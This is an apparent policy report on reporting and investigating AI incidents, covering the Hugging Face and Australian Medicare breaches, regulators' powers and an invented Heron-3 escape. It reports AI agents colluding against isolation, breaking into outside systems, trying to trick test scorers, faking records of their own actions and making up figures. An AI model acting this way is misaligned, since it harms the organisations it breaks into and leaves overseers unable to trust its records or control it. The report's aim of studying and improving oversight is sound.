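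Technical cooperation between competitors can break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million over talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel emissions. The companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

AI developers could make the same mistake. Northfield may tell its rivals that read-only proxies work, but the companies shouldn't agree that none of them will adopt a more expensive safeguard. They would also take a serious risk if they used a discussion of an incident to coordinate release dates or prices. A fixed agenda, a competition lawyer on the call and a written record would reduce the danger. In the United States, the companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned scheme. In 2014, the department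 told CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge the company's platform for sharing cyber threat information.

### Between countries

Inside the EU, most incident reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which decides what national authorities need. Under the AI Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, can also ask the AI Office for help if it can't get information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That deadline may be fast enough for an investigation, but not for a warning about an active AI agent. Article 78's confidentiality rules expressly leave authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could send an edited notice to all member states the same day.

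Sharing outside the EU is less organised. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to foreign regulators with which they have suitable confidentiality arrangements. AI safety institutes would be natural technical contacts, since the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release in 2024. But the international network of institutes has concentrated on testing methods, and testing a model together doesn't oblige either institute to warn the other about an incident.

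*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was one of the clearest gaps. The assessment would miss any secret arrangements between intelligence services, but Australia waited a month to hear about the Medicare breach, which suggests that the gap is real. Countries could start with a shared list of duty officers, which would take little effort to set up.

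### The US-China incident channel

The most ambitious attempt to fill this gap is between the United States and China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Within a week, both governments had announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a broader dialogue, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue was due to continue in November.

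The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A useful alert could be very short, giving only the affected system, the time, a statement that nobody had ordered the action and confirmation that the agents had stopped. None of this reveals how the model works. If the receiving government suspected a lie, it could check the times and the end of the activity against its own logs.

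The November talks produced little detail. Bessent had said beforehand that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements didn't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

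AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. It also covers military decisions, not alerts about accidents. These accounts of the meeting don't define an incident or give a start date for the channel. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

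Governments can share only what they know, even through a well-staffed channel, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The United States has no federal duty to report incidents, and until July 20 its government couldn't have told anyone whose AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best specialists work at private research institutes that can't demand a company's models or logs.

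### An independent clearing house

A clearing house could receive full reports, edit them and send warnings to agencies, competitors and other countries. Its staff would need to be people who don't work for a developer and have no power to fine one. It could hide sources better than a single company can by combining similar cases from several countries. It could also match a victim's traces, such as Hugging Face's log, against every developer's records without showing developers each other's data.

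The case against it is that the United States already has too many channels. A developer might deal with several federal agencies, the Frontier Model Forum and perhaps an AI-ISAC. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that in July the White House added Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws found by AI systems, run by the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that it checks submissions and removes duplicates before sending valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure platform. Gold Eagle could take Northfield's report of the Palisade flaw, but it isn't designed to explain why Heron-3 looked for a way out.

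State and private schemes add to the number of sharing arrangements, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how each one handles liability and confidentiality. A new body would need its own legal protections and would give spies another collection of secrets to steal. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. It has an obvious interest in this, but those centres already have members, secure systems and years of practice using handling labels.

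The work seems more necessary than a new institution to do it, so the government could pay an existing centre to run a small, separate AI unit for two years, with a board that includes likely victims and independent researchers as well as developers. The unit would edit warnings, match traces and delete full reports as soon as it no longer needed them. Agencies would have to accept a report to the unit in place of their own voluntary forms, or developers would simply have one more place to report to. Agencies could judge the unit by how many hours pass between a developer's first notice and the warning reaching the last recipient, and by how many recipients then find the same flaw in their own systems.

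## Investigating an incident with the developer's help

A warning to other companies can go out before anyone knows why an incident happened. Finding the cause takes longer, and an investigator can rarely do it without the developer, whose engineers know how the test worked, what the log entries mean and which records exist. An investigator who shuts the developer out will get facts wrong. But the findings could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract for the developer, so an investigator who gives it too much control may leave out its mistakes.

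### Two reviews of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI investigated the breach itself and published its technical report on August 26, 2026. The same day, two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI's own investigation was wider, covering the agents' behaviour from the spring onwards, the attack on Hugging Face and the later attack on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI, the security firm CrowdStrike helped the company's outside lawyers and checked key findings. Legal privilege may protect work done for lawyers, so outsiders may never learn exactly what CrowdStrike checked.

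The outside reviewers had a much narrower task. On July 29, nine days after OpenAI discovered its role, they and the company agreed on seven questions for the review to answer. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI added the question about the test and limited the review to the period from June 26 through July 13. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

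METR had already set out what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reports. The reviewers got some of it:

| What METR says investigators need | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
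| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No examination of how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI invited the reviewers for two days but ended up hosting them for six, over three visits. On the first visit, it gave them about 280 transcripts it had selected. The reviewers later searched these transcripts for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. The reviewers estimated that the full collection captured a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

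The extra records changed the findings. The reviewers did not discover until their third visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of the record of their own actions. If the review had ended after the planned two days, the public account would have been less complete and more reassuring. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the reviewers back, but it could have declined.

### What the reviewers found

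Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers had mistakenly included tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Many of the agents had these tasks and looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

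The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that expected Hugging Face to host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The outside reviewers estimated that around 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that want to tamper with the scoring.

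The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. The reviewers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions. All the successful fakes that the reviewers found were small tests of the method.

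The reviewers could not rule out more serious tampering. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they had no transcripts from that attack to check.

The reviewers also could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. This was the best way to cover so much material in six days, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would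 have noticed if it had.

The federal practices of October 2026 recommend checking such work with a model from a different family. OpenAI might refuse to send its raw transcripts to a competitor's model. Reviewers could avoid this by running an openly available model on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face did something similar when it analysed the attack.

The largest gap concerns OpenAI's decisions. The public has good independent evidence about what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how the company responded. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI discloses this and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The outside reviewers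 had no mandate to ask why the test continued or to check OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Who controlled the outside report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The two sides exchanged drafts for more than three weeks. OpenAI limited the reviewers to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. It also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the research model.

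OpenAI's comments went beyond trade secrets, and the reviewers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. As a safeguard, they stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report said so. Readers can therefore at least see where most of the important gaps are.

METR also depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about how this affected their review. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their choices during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free model access, so money was not the main problem. Any reviewer who depends on developers for future invitations will have a reason to be tactful.

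### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide information, give it access to the models and take corrective measures. In serious cases, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses these powers if the dialogues fail.

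A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

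These powers change the Office's negotiations with developers even if it never imposes a fine. Earlier in 2026, the Office depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said that the Office would make sure it got access to Mythos after August if necessary.

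*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent its first formal requests on August 29. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified the report.

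The Commission has confirmed less than this. In a speech on October 14, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring, but did not name the recipients. As of mid-October, the reported investigation had not gone beyond such requests, which come before formal proceedings and so do not mean that the Office has found a violation.

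The Office might also struggle to demand access to the research model that drove most of the attack if the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, though it could still ask about GPT-5.6 Sol. A court may have to decide whether a model still counts as under research after it has broken into another company's systems.

The Office may also not know what to ask about. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the Office, discovered that agents had taken over a wiki. The Office's capacity is also limited. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have many other duties. Answering seven questions about one incident took three specialists six days and $400,000 worth of computing.

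### How air-accident investigators use manufacturers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long had to investigate companies whose help it needs. After an air accident, it can invite the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union to join the investigation as "parties". Each must have been involved in the accident in some way and must send people with useful technical knowledge. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by right.

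The work then proceeds in stages:

1. Each party's representative signs an agreement to follow the NTSB's rules.
2. NTSB investigators lead small groups on subjects such as the engines or the flight recorders. The parties' experts join these groups, help examine the evidence and check the factual notes for errors.
3. The parties give the NTSB all the relevant information they have. They may not release information from the investigation without its approval, but they can use what they learn to fix an urgent safety problem.
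4. The parties may submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB normally publishes.
5. NTSB staff analyse the evidence without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

In a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, a Boeing engineer can explain how a part works but cannot help write the conclusion that the part failed. The NTSB can subpoena records. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using the underlying facts.

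The NTSB enforces these terms. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot driving system after Tesla published information about the crash. In 2024, Boeing gave journalists details of the investigation into a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to information from the investigation.

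The system has weaknesses. The research institute RAND warned in a review for the NTSB around 2000 that parties who expect lawsuits have a conflict of interest, and advised the board to use more independent experts. A subpoena also cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. In the 737 MAX 9 case, Boeing could not find records of the work on the panel, and its factory cameras had recorded over the relevant footage.

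AI investigators would depend on the company even more. The NTSB can take an aircraft's wreckage and flight recorders to its own laboratory, but the logs and models from an AI incident usually stay on the developer's computers. It would help to include parties with opposing interests, as the party system often does. In the Hugging Face case, the parties could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face, the maker of the software that the agents exploited, and the cloud company whose customer's system they used. Investigators could then have checked OpenAI's transcripts against Hugging Face's log, and Hugging Face's engineers would have had good reason to point out anything missing.

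### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has also tried putting industry experts on a review panel. President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to be set up in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the next year. Its members, who were senior federal officials and people from private companies, reviewed major cyber incidents together and published the lessons.

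The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into the email of 22 organisations and read the Commerce Secretary's messages. The board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. The board's usual deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor, and another member filled that role during the review.

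The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023, the company had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. It told the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside body asking, the error might have stood for much longer. The board never established how the hackers got the key.

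Microsoft cooperated with the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the board had no subpoena power and could not have forced the company to do so. The Biden administration had asked Congress to grant that power. The board's members also had no protection from dismissal. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them along with the members of its other advisory committees, while the board was examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI investigation body therefore needs to be established by statute and have members with fixed terms, particularly if it might criticise a company the government relies on.

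### Terms for an AI investigation

An agency could combine the NTSB's division of work with the access that METR recommends. It should agree with developers on the terms before an incident, as part of the planning described earlier.

The company should have to preserve evidence as soon as it suspects an incident. It would copy its logs and any messages between agents before rebuilding the affected systems, and give the investigator a hash of each copy. In the Hugging Face case, the outside reviewers saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the server the agents had been using. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so an investigator with a right to those records could have looked further back.

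The company should also make sure investigators can still run the models involved. OpenAI had a good safety reason to deactivate its research model, and an investigator should not be able to order it back into ordinary use. But a short test on machines with no outside connection would show whether the behaviour recurs without putting anyone else at risk.

Raw transcripts, code and models should stay on the company's premises, but investigators can interview staff and write their report elsewhere. They need permission to run their own searches on site, because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity. They should also choose whom to interview, including the people who decided whether to stop a test. Staff should be able to speak without a manager in the room.

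Investigators could take away their notes, calculations and short excerpts, but not model weights or complete transcripts. The company would keep a sealed copy of everything the investigators relied on, so a later reviewer or a court could check their work against the hashes.

Before publication, the company would have perhaps five working days to mark trade secrets, unpatched flaws and personal data. It could also point out factual errors. If the investigators disagreed, they would publish the company's reply beside the finding. The company could not ask for changes to the conclusions, the emphasis or the tone. These rules would remove the pressure that the METR and Redwood reviewers faced, while protecting information a competitor could copy.

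A retired judge with a technical adviser could settle the remaining trade-secret disputes within a week if both sides had approved the judge and adviser in advance. Government investigations could instead follow US air-accident law, which lets the NTSB publish a trade secret to protect health and safety. The NTSB must first notify the company and let it comment, unless the delay would be harmful.

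The case of OpenAI's research model shows how such a ruling might work. OpenAI removed some background on the model's training from the outside review. In its own report, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Readers need to know this because it may help explain why so many agents worked together. A judge could let investigators describe the training at that level of detail and withhold the recipe, which readers do not need.

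The published report should mark each omission and give its approximate length, the reason for it and whether it affects a conclusion. Omissions about an unpatched flaw should have an end date, so that the agency restores the passage once users have installed the fix. If the company withholds too much for the investigators to support a finding, they should say that they could not reach one.

### Mandatory investigations

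GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents to be mandatory. The Hugging Face reviews support this, because OpenAI cooperated more than many companies would and outsiders still could not examine its decisions or safeguards. A developer with more to hide could choose not to invite any outside reviewers.

Compulsion may make engineers more guarded, which is one argument against it. The METR and Redwood reviewers praised OpenAI's researchers for answering questions openly, but people tend to say less when they expect their answers to reach a regulator. Air-accident investigation suggests that subpoena power and day-to-day cooperation can coexist, although it helps that the NTSB cannot fine anyone. An AI investigator should likewise be separate from the agencies that impose penalties, and the use restrictions discussed earlier should apply to what the developer's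 staff tell it.

Cost is a more practical objection. If each of the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed needed $400,000 of computing, the total would be $12 million, which exceeds CAISSI's annual budget even without investigators' pay. Most of those cases were probably much simpler, but the total shows why the threshold matters.

A reasonable threshold for an agency investigation would be that someone suffers serious harm or an agent takes control of another organisation's systems. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, but the visa applications would not. For smaller incidents, the developer would write its own report, and the agency would check a random sample of these reports. The agency should also be able to investigate when a victim disputes the developer's account.

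METR suggests that a narrow first investigation could establish the basic facts quickly. An agency might publish those facts within 30 days and take up to a year to examine the causes. In the United States, Congress would have to create the duty and the power to enforce it. Until then, CAISI could offer developers a voluntary agreement with the terms above. A developer could refuse to sign, but its refusal would at least be public.

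### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. These evaluators work inside a developer continuously instead of arriving after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

This could save a lot of time in an incident. Evaluators who already had accounts, security clearance and working knowledge of the company's systems could have started on July 20 instead of waiting nine days for an agreement. They could also have told later investigators which records existed. If they had seen security alerts as they arrived, they might have questioned the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

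Evaluators who are embedded in a company for months may come to share its assumptions. US bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and rotate them partly for this reason. Embedded evaluators may also have approved the test or safeguard that later failed, and would then be judging their own work. They should therefore secure the evidence and give the investigators a statement, but leave the conclusions to people who had no part in the original decisions.

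The value of the pledges will depend on the evaluators' contracts. An evaluator whom the company can remove at any time, or who needs its permission to contact the government, has little independence. Each contract should run for a fixed term and give the evaluator access to internal tests as well as finished models. It should also let the evaluator report a control incident directly to a named agency, and require the company to explain publicly why if it ends the contract early.

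## Deciding what the public is told

Three groups outside government have a claim to information about an AI incident. People and organisations affected by the incident need to know quickly what the agent reached and whether it still has access, so that they can protect themselves. Voters and legislators need names, dates and decisions to judge how the company and its regulators behaved, but they can usually wait until someone has checked the facts. Researchers need comparable records of many cases to find patterns, such as a type of safeguard that keeps failing.

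A single decision about whether to go public can't serve everyone who needs to know. If a company waits until it has a full account, victims hear too late. In a 2026 Australian incident, the victim heard nearly three months after the event. If a regulator publishes only yearly totals, voters can't tell which company failed.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards of its public products and that it never intended to release. The model was supposed to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

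It ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read anyone's medical records.

On November 23, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. The dates below are Australian and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

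| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, which it found while reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
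| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Under its *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software, OpenAI prefers to use such inboxes. The company seems to have handled a break-in by its own agent as if it were a routine bug report. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon telling the inquiry that OpenAI staff thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

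OpenAI had an easier way to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks.

The email also contained what may have been a serious mistake. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A victim needs this kind of correction more urgently than anyone else, because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them.

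Officials' first statements were incomplete too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the agents' activity on three other government websites as "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried and failed to get around access controls at a national health statistics agency.

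At the October hearing, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has since reported another hack faster, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Kwon.

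### Which part of the delay trade secrecy could justify

The public learned about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, and then 29 more to report it. The Australian government took the last 14.

The company did not disclose the incident during the first 54 days because it had not noticed it, not because it was protecting trade secrets. Better monitoring, rather than a stricter publication rule, would have shortened that period.

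Trade secrecy doesn't explain the next 29 days either. Kwon's reason was uncertainty about the facts. The email described a flaw in a government server and a few things the model had done there, none of which would help a competitor. OpenAI could have sent much the same message on August 13. It published the agent's research task in September, so it evidently didn't consider the task a valuable secret.

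Security justified part of the final 14 days, because until Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, an announcement could have led other attackers to a flaw they could still exploit. That reason concerned the victim's systems, not the developer's secrets, and it became much weaker once the portal was offline.

The government spent the other nine days checking logs and briefing ministers. During that time, the agency's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. It is reasonable to coordinate an announcement for a day or two, but not to give an open-ended veto to an agency, especially one that had taken a day and a half to see the warning and that publicity might embarrass. Any publication deadline should therefore bind the government as well as the company.

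OpenAI could reasonably have kept its training methods out of every message it sent. That would have shortened the messages without delaying them.

### Australia's proposed rules

On November 10, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" and a new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties. The government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies covered.

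The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare breach. According to HeadTopics, the government plans to set a deadline for AI companies to inform affected parties, but hasn't decided its length, and companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. A parliamentary committee went further in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee wants to stop regulators from penalising a company using information it had to report, while leaving them free to investigate independently. As of early December, these were still proposals, and the government intends to legislate in 2027.

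The duty to inform affected parties would be the most useful addition. California's SB 53 requires developers to notify the state but not the victim, and the US federal practices of October 2026 only recommend telling victims. An Australian law should also define what counts as notice. An unread email doesn't protect anyone, so the company should have to get a reply from a named person by the deadline, and should telephone if it doesn't get one within a few hours.

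The government hasn't fully met the standard it wants to set for companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government released the review's recommendations but not the full report, which contains the findings behind them. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The report may well describe weaknesses in government systems that still need fixing, but a redacted version could leave those out and still explain why a warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

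### What existing laws require companies and agencies to publish

From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's Attorney General must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports.

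SB 53 has different rules for documents that developers publish themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents for the same reasons, or to comply with another law, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must also keep the full text for five years.

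This redaction rule is good, but it doesn't apply to incident reports, because developers don't have to publish those. If a Californian developer has one critical safety incident in 2027, the public may eventually see it counted in a total. New York's RAISE Act has an equivalent redaction rule and also provides for annual reports.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a much shorter deadline for companies with publicly traded securities. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hamper the response. The US Attorney General can delay the disclosure,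 at first for up to 30 days, if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

AI legislation could copy the structure of the SEC rule, which has a fixed deadline, limited exceptions and a named official who decides on delays. But the rule would miss many AI incidents. It defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems and data, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that breaks into someone else's. It also requires disclosure only of incidents that matter to investors, and the Medicare breach might not have qualified because it did little financial damage to OpenAI.

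The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that in the EU, developers report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. The US federal government had no public reporting standard either when the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the final version had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models before release. Companies couldn't easily check the text because the White House had shown it to them at a meeting where they weren't allowed to scan or photograph it.

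### OpenAI's framework for publishing incidents

OpenAI filled part of this gap itself on September 16, 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, so it includes incidents without a break-in.

Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

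- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further investigation within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline.

Each OpenAI incident report describes what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI can publish a report before it has solved the problem. In one of the first six cases, a model searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for a company's earnings figures, and made the figures up when that failed.

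The reports are specific enough to be useful, and no law required OpenAI to publish them. But OpenAI has no deadline for reporting the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach presumably would have too, since it involved a foreign government. OpenAI had known about that breach for at least five weeks when it launched the framework, but didn't include it among the six reports. It may have had a good reason, since Services Australia had taken the portal offline only a day or so earlier, but readers of the six reports could not have known that a more serious case was waiting.

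OpenAI also decides for itself what to publish. Its officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Leaving out repeats may be sensible in a research paper, but anyone trying to work out how often the behaviour occurs needs them to be reported.

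OpenAI acknowledges that the six reports are incomplete and don't show how common misalignment is. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. A first criterion could be that any incident affecting an outside organisation gets a publication date, which the company can postpone only if it gives a reason.

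### A release schedule for one incident

The invented Northfield incident shows how such dates might work. On March 4, Northfield's unreleased model Heron-3 escapes from a test through a flaw in the Palisade package proxy and gets into the order system of Marlow Hospital Supplies, where it reads 400 orders and changes two. Palisade's maker releases a fix on March 25, and Northfield completes its investigation on May 4.

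| Information | Government | Affected parties | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | March 5 | March 5 | March 6 | March 18 |
| Harm | March 5; full count by March 25 | March 5, with a list of the orders read or changed | March 6, in one sentence | March 18 |
| Affected parties | March 5 | Marlow on March 5; its customers by March 8 | Refused: the name wouldn't help them secure their own systems | March 18 for the industry; name refused unless Marlow agrees, because it could attract more attackers |
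| Model name | March 5 | March 5, in confidence | May 18; refused until then because it could reveal product plans | May 18; refused until then for the same reason |
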